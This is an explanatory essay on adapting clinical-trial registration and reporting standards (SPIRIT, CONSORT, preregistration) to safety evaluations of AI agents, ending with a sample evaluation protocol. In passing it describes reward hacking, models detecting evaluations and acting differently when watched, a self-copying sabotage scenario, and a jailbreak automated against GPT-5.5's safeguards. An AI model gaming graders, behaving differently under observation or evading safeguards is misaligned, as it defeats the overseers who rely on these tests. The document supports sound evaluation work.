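# Reporting standards for safety evaluations of AI agents, modeled on clinical trial protocols

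## What an agent safety evaluation is, and why clinical trials are taken as a model

In a safety evaluation of an AI agent, evaluators give the agent a task, let it act in a controlled setting, and judge from its actions how dangerous it could be. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations, and developers rely on the results when deciding whether to release a model and with what protections. Outsiders mostly see the result as a number in a report. Medical researchers have published comparable numbers from drug trials for far longer, and since the 1990s medical journals and methodologists have developed rules for what must be reported with them. Some researchers now want to apply those rules to evaluations of AI agents.

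### From a model to an agent, and through one run

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a command, such as an instruction to open a file, and the harness executes it in the environment and returns the output. The model then writes the next command, and the loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the budget runs out. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes how the harness turns emails, chat messages and file listings into text for the model, and turns the model's text into actions. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026),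 a model may finish a long task in a harness that retries failed actions but never finish it in a simpler one.

The evaluation therefore tests the model and the harness together. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a possible run. The agent's task is to fix a flaw that lets people log in with an empty password. It reads the login code, edits it, runs the tests and stops, while the evaluation software saves everything the agent wrote and did as the transcript. One program then checks that the repaired software rejects empty passwords, another scans the code for faults, a third searches the security log for the blocked login, and a second language model scores the code against a written rubric. If the evaluator requires every check to pass, one poor rubric score fails the run, but the same run could succeed if the evaluator combines the results into a weighted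 score.

Graders can check the transcript or the final state of the environment, and the two can lead to different grades. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says at the end of the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the database contains no reservation. A grade can also follow the grading rule but misjudge how well the agent did. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task in a public benchmark because it found a loophole in the booking policy, and Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer than the expected one. Evaluators usually repeat each task because a model's output varies from run to run.

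### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what an agent can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a capability roughly as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried. Safety evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. They put work into elicitation because a poor set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless.

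A propensity evaluation measures what an agent tends to do, which can differ from what it is able to do. A model may know how to guide someone towards a biological weapon and still decline. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for a tendency to sabotage safety research by giving each the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company. A questionnaire would have taken less work, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answers about hypothetical situations are poor evidence about agents. In the questionnaire version of one of their scenarios, the model reads that the company will retire it tomorrow and chooses whether to copy itself. The agent's version contains a lunch chat, a fire-safety policy and an email about a software upgrade, and the agent would have to infer that a newer version will replace it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum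 and Young call their evidence preliminary, but it is enough reason not to present questionnaire scores as findings about an agent.

A safeguard evaluation tests how well the filters, monitors and trained refusals that are meant to stop users from getting harmful help from a model work in practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a procedure for this. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and against which attackers, then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence (for instance by having experts attack the system), plans regular retests, and decides whether all this is sufficient. The result depends on the attacker as much as on the agent, so the report should state the attacker's skill and resources.

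A report has to state which kind of evaluation it describes, because the same event can be a success in one kind and a problem in another. Suppose an agent refuses a hacking task. In a safeguard evaluation, the refusal is a success for the protections. In a capability evaluation, it hides the ability the evaluator wanted to measure, and OpenAI recommends that reports give the number of samples that refusals compromised. In a propensity evaluation, the refusal may be the behavior being measured.

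Published guidance covers propensity least. OpenAI's playbook leaves out claims about propensity because they need more work. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the best-practice document of a network of nine countries and the European Union, mainly covers automated capability tests. It excludes propensity, safeguard and agent evaluations, though it notes that much of its advice also applies to agents.

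### What "the agent completed 30% of tasks" leaves out

Suppose a report says only that an agent completed 30% of its tasks. The reader does not know which version of which model the evaluators tested, in what harness, with which tools, or with safeguards on or off. The reader also does not know what the tasks were or how many there were. Completing 30% of jobs that take an expert a week would be a very different finding from completing 30% of beginners' exercises, and if there were only ten tasks, three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. Without knowing the token budget, the reader cannot tell whether the agent could not do the other 70% or ran out of tokens.

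The number of attempts can move the figure almost anywhere. Evaluators write pass@k for the chance of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. With a success rate p on each run, and all tasks equally hard:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds in 30% of single runs scores 97% if it gets ten runs per task and needs only one success, but under 3% if it must succeed in three runs out of three. An agent that succeeds in only 3.5% of single runs would score 30% if it got ten runs per task and needed one success. But an agent that always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 30% under all of these rules, so readers also need the results for each task.

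The score also depends on how the evaluator counts lost runs. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each, and 30 runs succeed while 40 end in a crash or a refusal. The score is 30% if the lost runs stay in the denominator and 50% if the evaluator drops them. Readers can't tell from the word "completed" who or what graded the runs, or whether anyone looked for reward hacking, such as an agent copying a solution file left in the environment. The evaluator may have made all these choices before the first run, or may have tried twenty versions and reported the one that looked best.

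### Registration, SPIRIT and CONSORT

Medicine addressed that last suspicion with registered protocols. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would consider new trials only if the researchers had entered them in a public registry by the time they enrolled the first patient. ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration* describes the problem as selective reporting, in which trials with unwelcome or inconclusive results tended to stay unpublished and doctors judged treatments from the trials that were published. A registry entry must state the intervention, the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcomes, who may take part and how many people the researchers plan to enrol. The current rule, in ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, requires 24 items, and the editors hold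 that registering a trial after the fact serves none of the purposes of registration. Anyone can check the published result against this dated summary of the protocol.

A dated plan is of little use if it is vague. SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials) is a checklist of what a trial protocol should contain. It was first published in 2013 because many protocols did not adequately describe basics such as the primary outcome, the sample size calculation or the measurement of adverse events. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) updated the checklist, which now has 34 items, after a survey of 317 people and a meeting of 30 experts. For an outcome such as blood pressure, it requires researchers to specify the variable (systolic pressure), the metric (such as change from baseline), how they will aggregate it across patients, and the time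 point. An evaluator who specified "completed 30% of tasks" in the same detail would remove much of the ambiguity.

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is the matching checklist for the published report. It was created in 1996 to fix trial reports that were too incomplete for readers to appraise the trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents a version with 30 items and a flow diagram showing how many participants entered each group, received the treatment, left and why, and were included in the analysis. Authors also have to report all harms and any important changes they made after the trial began. Journals that endorse CONSORT publish more complete reports, though the checklist may not be the cause. Hopewell and colleagues warn against using it to rate a trial's quality, since authors can report a bad trial completely.

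Both checklists already have versions for AI, but these serve a different kind of study. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) added 15 items to SPIRIT, and *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 to CONSORT. Both cover trials in which the AI is the treatment and patients are the subjects. Several items also work well for agent evaluations, including the version of the algorithm, the handling of unusable inputs and the analysis of errors. But according to the review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), no current clinical guideline fully covers an agent's tools, permissions, memory or execution traces. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives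 33 guidelines for trials that randomise people to work with or without AI, but those trials measure the people. Most agent evaluations have no human participants and need something else in that role.

### The mapping and where it breaks

| In a clinical trial | In an agent evaluation | What CONSORT requires of the trial report |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Agent configuration: model version, harness, tools, budget, safeguards | Enough detail to allow replication |
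| Participants | Tasks, and the runs on each task | Eligibility criteria and numbers |
| Endpoint | Scoring rule: the grader, and how runs add up to a score | Variable, metric, aggregation, time point |
| Dropouts | Failed or refused runs: those that crashed or that the agent declined | Losses and exclusions, with reasons |
| Adverse events | Harmful side effects, such as deleted files or leaked data | All harms or unintended events |

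This is one possible mapping. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) treats the agents as the participants and follows STROBE, the medical checklist for observational studies. In one cohort, 200 agents performed 3,600 tasks, and in another, 106 performed 2,120. This approach suits questions about how agents in a population differ. Someone deciding whether to release one particular agent is closer to a regulator reviewing one drug. Even then, CONSORT's items on random allocation do not apply to the many evaluations that test a single agent with no comparison group.

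A deeper difference is that recruiting another patient is slow and expensive, whereas trying another configuration in a simple experiment with an AI agent takes seconds and costs cents, as Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. Long runs cost more, but seldom as much as another patient. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse, so a researcher who chose among them afterwards could have reported either, or no effect. A registration date also protects less here than in medicine, because an evaluator could run a small study in an evening and register it the next morning. But cheap runs also let evaluators repeat every task many times,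 and let outsiders with access to the agent check the result.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that clinical checklists assume a fixed treatment, such as a drug that will be the same molecule in five years. AI developers, however, update models and rewrite prompts within months. A provider can even change a model's behaviour without changing its name, so Vaccaro wants researchers to record the date of access along with the exact version. Safeguard results can also become outdated when somebody finds a new way round the protections, even if the agent hasn't changed.

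Tasks are also poor equivalents of patients, because they usually aren't drawn from a defined population. People in a trial are not a random sample either, but the eligibility criteria describe the population they come from. Anthropic advises developers to start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, and to choose capability tasks that the agent mostly fails at first. This is sensible advice for improving a product, but the resulting success rate describes only that collection of tasks. An agent that completes 30% of them may do far better or far worse on the work people give it.

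The subject may also notice the test. Patients know they are in a trial, and blinding hides only which treatment they get. A propensity evaluation requires more than that, because the agent must behave as it would if there were no trial. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that detects the test may behave well because evaluators are watching, or badly because it thinks the simulation has no consequences, so the error can go either way. Transcripts reveal only some of this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites UK government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

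More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. In simulated deployments, all three rates were within 2.6 times those in real use, much closer than in conventional tests. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any awareness that a model puts into words, but cautions that a model may be aware of a test without saying so.

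## What registering trials in advance changed in medicine

Registration gave outsiders a way to catch researchers who replaced a trial's planned outcome with another or never published the results. Many researchers went on doing both, partly because few people checked. The evidence that registration also made published results more reliable is weaker than its advocates sometimes suggest.

### How registration became compulsory

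In 1997, before the journal editors had a registration rule, the United States passed an act that required researchers to register tests of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. The act also created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) notes that compliance was incomplete and describes the scandals that drew public attention to withheld trial results. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit for suppressing results in which its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics then accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that a class of painkillers, including Vioxx, raised the risk of heart disease.

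The medical editors' rule took effect in 2005, and *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) calls it the key reason that registration spread. An entry on ClinicalTrials.gov must give the trial's purpose, design, outcomes, eligibility criteria, locations and recruitment status, according to *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, adds to this list the funding source and when researchers will assess each outcome. The timing matters because researchers who measure pain after four, eight and twelve weeks could otherwise choose which of the three results to report.

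The editors had no power over a company that was willing to publish nothing. The US Congress addressed this in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007, which requires the sponsors of certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal publishes them, within a year of the last participant's final visit for the primary outcome. The law took effect slowly, according to DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. People disagreed for years about which trials it covered, the government did not publish a clarifying rule until 2016, and the first results under that rule were due in January 2018. The rule lets the FDA fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each missing result. In February 2020 a federal court extended the reporting requirement to trials conducted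 between 2007 and 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin found evidence in favour of registration in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a statistically significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publishing them and none of the earlier ones.

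Registration could produce such a drop by taking away the choice of outcome. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures twelve independent outcomes and tests each at the usual 5% level. Half of the false alarms will favour the drug, so the chance of at least one apparent benefit is

1 − 0.975¹² ≈ 26%

Real outcomes overlap, which lowers the figure, but a researcher who can choose the primary outcome after seeing the results still has a good chance of finding something to report. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome this way, nearly half of the trials might have been reported as successes, which is close to the earlier rate.

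This comparison is suggestive, but the later trials were all registered and the earlier ones were not, so it cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim, though they argue against several rival explanations. The later trials were no more likely to test a drug against an effective alternative, since 64% used a placebo, compared with 60% before. Industry involvement was very common in the later trials, which would normally push results in the positive direction. Two other explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less to add, and NHLBI had taken a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

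According to the paper's own list, 18 of the 25 later trials also received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so their researchers can only have registered them there partway through. A late entry can still stop someone from switching outcomes after seeing the final data, but it can't show that the registered outcome was the original one.

Very large trials often fail to show a benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* counted 120 very large trials and found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33, or 28%. The 8% in the heart trials is lower still, although with only 25 trials the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. Registration probably explains part of the fall, but these data can't show how much.

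### Comparing registry entries with published papers

A more direct test is to compare each paper with its registry entry. NEJM Clinician summarises a check of 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology that prominent journals published in 2008, three years after the editors' rule took effect. Of these trials, 28% were unregistered, another 14% were registered only after the trial ended, and 12% had a missing or unclear primary outcome in the registry. Of the 147 trials with an adequate entry, 46 (31%) published outcomes that differed from the registered ones. The investigators could assess the effect of the change in only 23 of those 46 trials, and in 19 of the 23 it favoured a statistically significant result.

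Late registration was also common outside that sample. The trade publication HealthExec reports that in a study of 113 trial protocols approved in 2007, 61% of the trials were registered within a month of the start.

Goldacre and colleagues wanted to know what journals would do if someone promptly pointed out such discrepancies. Their project, COMPare, covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they listed every outcome planned in a protocol dated before the trial began, or in the registry entry if they found no such protocol. They then searched the paper and its appendices for each outcome. They accepted any change that the paper disclosed, as CONSORT does.

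Papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors did not identify as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy that called for a correction letter. That figure makes the problem look worse to most readers than it is, since one missing secondary outcome was enough to count. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome entirely. COMPare didn't test whether the changes made treatments look better.

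The team sent a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23:

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 | Rejected all |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 | Rejected all |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 | Printed after 150 days on average |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | Online at once, some later in print; editors disputed the method |
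| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 | Online at once; one formal correction |

CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers, but the *New England Journal* told the COMPare team that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". It also attributed missing outcomes to a lack of space, although papers in the sample had each added several new ones. Editors at *JAMA* considered inaccurate registry entries the responsibility of the people who oversee registries. The *New England Journal* thought that interested readers could compare the planned and reported outcomes themselves, which had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial.

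Some of the editors' objections deserve more weight. *Annals* complained that registry entries are often vague or out of date and that there can be good reasons to change a plan. COMPare had to rely on registry entries for more than half of its trials, because only 29 had a public protocol from before the start. But an outdated entry is itself a failure of registration, and the trialists could have stated a good reason for a change in their paper. The team shared all its assessments publicly, and researchers and editors with a strong motive to find mistakes found two errors among 756 discrepancies.

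Registration did not stop outcome switching, even in the most prestigious journals, though it may have reduced it. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier comparisons, in which the median share of trials with a primary-outcome discrepancy was 31%, and they see little sign of strong improvement since. Nobody has a good baseline for measuring any reduction, because unregistered trials seldom have a public plan to compare with the paper.

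### Results that never appeared

Compliance with the 2007 act is simpler to check, because it depends on whether a result is on the registry by the deadline. DeVito and colleagues wrote software to identify every trial on ClinicalTrials.gov that was due to report under the clarified law, and in September 2019 it found 4,209. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (41%) and at all for 2,686 (64%). The on-time share had stopped rising in July 2018.

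After adjustment for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-commercial sponsors had. Sponsors with many registered trials were also much more likely to report on time than those with few, perhaps because they had staff for the work. The US government reported 31% of its own trials on time, the lowest rate of any group.

Some trials that post no results in a registry publish them elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that reached their primary completion date between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had summary results in a registry, but 69% had a journal article, and 81% had reported results in some form within five years. Doctors could therefore eventually find results for most of the trials, but five years is a long time to wait for evidence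 about a treatment.

DeVito and colleagues blame weak enforcement. By their estimate, the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record of any fine or other enforcement action under the rule. The agency had told them that it preferred voluntary compliance. It has since begun to act on individual cases. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 over unreported results.

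Even a poorly enforced law requiring trials to report results may do some good. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that in October 2020 nearly 90% of the universities' due trials had no results on the registry. The American law covered only four of those unreported trials. A year earlier, sponsors had left 36% of the due trials covered by the law unreported. That figure includes companies, which report more reliably, but the gap is still large enough to suggest that a legal duty matters.

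### Registration in psychology

Psychologists took up registration later, usually under the name preregistration, and they have studied its effects more closely. In the ordinary version, researchers file a dated plan online and then run the study. In the other, called a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results.

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 standard psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. According to the preprint, they drew the standard papers at random from a search of 633 journals for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis".

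A gap of 52 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance, but it combines several effects. A Registered Report limits the authors' freedom to reanalyse the data until they find a positive result. It also removes editors' temptation to reject a disappointing result. Researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, which would lower the success rate even if they were no more honest.

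Little evidence suggests that the extra null results come from worse research. In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics. The Registered Reports scored no lower on any of 19 criteria, including creativity, and much higher on rigour.

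The evidence for ordinary preregistration is less impressive. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others from the same years and on related topics. The researchers expected fewer positive results and smaller effects in the preregistered group. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Average effect sizes, expressed as correlations, were 0.29 and 0.36 respectively, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.175).

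Some authors cite this study for the opposite conclusion. Vaccaro, arguing for preregistering experiments with AI agents, lists it among three papers as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but it established neither. Scheel and colleagues found more null results, but only for Registered Reports, and they did not compare effect sizes. Schäfer and Schwarz's *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (2019) does support both claims. It found a median effect of 0.16 in preregistered publications and 0.36 in the rest, and the preregistered effects remained small when Registered Reports were excluded.

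These studies may disagree because they counted different things. Schäfer and Schwarz took one key result from each paper. van den Akker and colleagues took nearly every result in the papers without preregistration, including minor ones that researchers had less reason to inflate, which could have hidden a real difference. Their interval for the difference in effect size is also consistent with a modest reduction. But they matched studies by topic, so differences between subfields are less likely to have skewed their comparison.

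Van den Akker and colleagues did find that preregistered studies were better planned. Of the preregistered studies, 55% based their sample size on a power analysis (a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size), compared with 23% of the others. Their median sample was 216 people, compared with 116. But they acknowledge that careful researchers may be more willing to preregister, so even this difference may not be an effect of preregistration.

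Newer work in neighbouring fields suggests that preregistered studies report fewer positive results, though the data are limited. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* examined 515 studies of links between brain measurements and psychological traits. Of the 26 that mentioned a preregistration, 81% reported at least one significant link, compared with 97% of the rest. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, cite similar evidence from parapsychology, where an early form of Registered Report produced fewer significant results than ordinary articles.

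Together, the psychological studies support Registered Reports more strongly than plans that nobody reviews. This is consistent with what happened in medicine, where journals required a registry entry but often ignored its contents.

### What a registry needs

A registry entry needs a date that its author can't change and that is earlier than the data. There should also be only one authoritative version. For one trial, the COMPare team found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period. The trial's researchers could have matched almost any paper to one of those sets.

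The primary outcome has to be specific enough for an outside reader to recognise it in the paper. In a dispute over one hepatitis C trial, the *New England Journal* insisted that it had published a result COMPare had marked as missing. Even its expert editors had confused the planned measurement, taken four weeks after treatment ended, with the one in the paper, taken in the fourth week of treatment.

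Plans also change for good reasons, so a registry should keep every earlier version public, as ClinicalTrials.gov does. The COMPare researchers added two outcomes to their own plan at the end of the study and identified them as additions in the paper, which is all they had asked other researchers to do.

The duty to post results should apply whether or not a journal would publish them, and it should be hard to avoid through neglect. Under the American law, a sponsor is responsible for the accuracy of its entry. If an out-of-date entry makes a trial appear overdue, the sponsor is in breach even if its results are not yet due. This gives sponsors a reason to keep their entries current and lets outsiders judge compliance from the public record.

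Finally, someone has to check compliance. Software can do part of this, because a program can easily read dates and detect whether results are present. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* uses this method to name the sponsors of overdue trials, and notes that the FDA does not publicly track compliance. Goldacre (2015) had already argued in *How to Get All Trials Reported* for such audits and for individual accountability for missing results. Comparing registered outcomes with reported ones takes people much longer. COMPare had planned to continue beyond its six weeks but stopped because of the workload and the rejected letters. Journals could make the same comparison with less effort before publication, because editors can ask authors to explain any discrepancy they notice.

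## Writing and registering the protocol of an agent evaluation

The plan for an agent evaluation has to cover more than a drug trial's, because the evaluator chooses the harness, prompts, budget and grader as well as the outcome and the statistics. Each choice can change the score, and readers of the report normally see only the combination the evaluator kept.

### Why flexibility is worse than in human studies

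The 2,430 combinations in Vaccaro's anchoring experiment came from only six choices: nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The strongest anchoring scored above 1 on an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Even with the prompt fixed, there are 84 ways to choose three of the nine models, so a researcher could have reported three that happened to agree and presented this selected result as a robustness check.

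Some of the spread in the results reflects real differences between models and between questions, so an evaluator testing one model on fixed tasks could change its score by less than the full spread. The evaluator would still be able to choose the prompt, the retry policy and how to treat refusals.

Experiments with agents, unlike studies of people, usually cost little to repeat. Conventional machine-learning benchmarks are also cheap to rerun, but their questions and metrics are fixed. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that researchers register systematic reviews of published studies, although reanalysing those studies costs almost nothing. Sharing the code is no substitute for registration, because others can use it to repeat the reported version but not to learn about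 the versions the researcher abandoned. The case for registration is even stronger for safety evaluations, because outsiders often can't access the unreleased model or the private tasks.

### The claim settles the harness and the budget

A protocol should begin with the claim the evaluation will test. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook distinguishes three kinds of claim, and each needs a different set-up.

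A claim about **strong elicitation** describes what an agent can do when evaluators draw out its best credible performance. The harness, tools and budget should be the strongest that a capable user would reasonably use. GPT-5.5, for instance, did better on OpenAI's long cyber tasks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant context as a run gets longer. An evaluator who left compaction out would have attributed a limit of the harness to the model. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator can claim only a lower bound.

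In a **controlled comparison**, the claim is that one agent outperforms another under the same conditions. The evaluator keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and uses either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. OpenAI gives the example of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and estimates the length of tasks they can complete. When METR changed its tasks and software, it retested models under the new set-up. A shared harness may suit one model better than another, so this kind of comparison can't establish the most that either model could do.

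To support a claim about safeguard robustness, testers need the harness and budget that an attacker would have. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's protections, its experts found a jailbreak, or a pattern of prompting that gets round the safeguards, that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the pattern at every turn. Testing typed prompts alone would have supported a much narrower claim. But too large a budget can lead evaluators to overstate the danger from attackers who could never match it.

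OpenAI leaves claims about propensity open, partly because a harness that supports longer work may also change the unintended behaviour evaluators want to observe. Someone writing a protocol for a propensity evaluation therefore has to justify the harness separately. A reasonable start is to copy the harness in which people will use the agent.

### From the primary outcome to the record of changes

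Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model needs stronger safeguards against misuse by hackers. The evaluators have 60 multi-step cyber tasks and plan to run each one four times. The developer has agreed to add the safeguards if the model's success rate under strong elicitation exceeds 35%.

"Success rate" is too vague for a **primary outcome**. If an agent succeeds in 35% of runs on every task, its chance of succeeding at least once in four runs (pass@4) is about 82%, but its chance of succeeding in all four (pass^4) is only 1.5%. The protocol should specify which measure is the primary outcome, who or what grades each run, and when a run ends. If a language model grades the runs, Vaccaro also wants its version and prompt fixed in advance.

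The protocol should specify the **agent configuration** equally precisely, including the exact model version, the harness, the tools, the sampling settings, the budget and the state of the safeguards. Vaccaro asks for prompts to be included word for word, since small changes in wording or format can alter a model's behavior.

The **number of tasks and runs** determines how precise the result can be. With n tasks, k runs on each and a true success rate p, the standard error is roughly

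√[ p(1 − p)/(nk) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ]

where ρ measures how alike the runs on one task are. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task. For 60 tasks, four runs and a rate of 35%, the 95% margin is 6 percentage points at ρ = 0 and 12 at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.5 it is 9.5. Going from four runs per task to forty would reduce that only to 8.6, whereas doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to 6.7. Evaluators with money to spare should usually write more tasks.

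Protocols also need a rule for tasks that turn out to be impossible, for instance because a file is missing. Someone who hasn't seen the agent's results should decide which tasks to remove. Otherwise it is tempting to look for faults only in the tasks with inconvenient results.

The protocol also has to specify how to count runs lost to crashes or refusals. In this example, counting them as failures is lenient, because it lowers the score and so helps the developer avoid extra safeguards. A simple precaution is to calculate the score twice, once counting every lost run as a failure and once as a success. If the two scores fall on different sides of 35%, the lost runs could have decided the outcome.

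The **decision rule** has to cover results near the threshold. A score of 31% with a margin of error of nine points is weak evidence that the true rate is below a 35% threshold. The evaluators can then collect more data, or the developer can treat the agent as if it had crossed the threshold. If the evaluators keep adding runs until the confidence interval falls on the side they want, they will be wrong more often than the stated 5%, so a plan that allows extra runs needs a statistical correction for checking the results repeatedly.

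The protocol should also state what would count against the conclusion. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), any finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability assumes that the evaluators thought of the relevant threats, that failure on the test tasks implies failure at the real ones, and that the elicitation was good enough. The paper doubts that anyone can currently justify all of these assumptions for AI systems acting on their own, but evaluators can at least name observations that would undermine them. For example, if most failures come from broken tools, the low score is evidence about the harness. STREAM, a reporting checklist for chemical and biological evaluations, also has an item on this. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, went further. Its preregistration committed the abstract to a specific statement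 for each range of possible results, which left less room to soften an unwelcome finding.

Finally, the protocol needs a procedure for recording changes. Each entry should give the date, the reason and whether the person making the change had already seen results. The last item matters most to readers, because someone who has seen the scores could choose a change for its effect on them.

### A one-page protocol

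For the invented evaluation, the whole plan fits on a page:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | Under strong elicitation, the agent completes at most 35% of multi-step cyber tasks of this kind. |
| Primary outcome | For each task, the share of its four runs in which the agent retrieves a secret string within the budget, averaged over all tasks. A program grades the runs. Two reviewers read every success and reclassify reward hacking as failure. |
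| Secondary outcomes | Share of tasks solved at least once; cost per success. |
| Agent | Model snapshot of 2 November, in a version trained not to refuse; harness version 15, prompts attached; command line and web browser; no filters. |
| Budget | 5 million tokens or 8 hours per run, whichever runs out first. |
| Tasks and runs | The 60 tasks on the attached list, four runs each, 240 in total. A specialist who has seen no results may remove impossible tasks. |
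| Lost runs | Evaluators repeat a run once if the environment or network fails. A second crash counts as a failure, as does any refusal. They also calculate the score with all lost runs as successes. |
| Decision rule | Above 35%, the developer adds the stronger safeguards before release. At or below 35%, the result is inconclusive if the second score or the 95% interval (allowing for similarity between runs on a task) reaches above 35%. The developer then adds the safeguards until a new registered evaluation settles the question. |
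| Evidence against a low score | Tool errors cause more than a tenth of the failures, or an outside team with one week and the tuning tasks raises the success rate on those tasks by more than 5 points. Either makes a low score inconclusive. |
| Development history | Evaluators tried 15 harness versions on 20 separate tuning tasks, with success rates from 12% to 29%, and kept the best. Nobody has run this model on the 60 tasks. |
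| Changes | A dated entry for each, with the reason and whether its author had seen results. |
| Deposit | Full text lodged with an outside institute on 9 November. First run on 10 November. |

Writing this down before the first run lets the developer see that, at ρ = 0.5, the agent would have to score about 26% or less for the whole interval to stay below 35%. A developer who finds that too demanding can pay for more tasks before the run instead of arguing about the margin of error afterward.

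### Templates that evaluators can borrow

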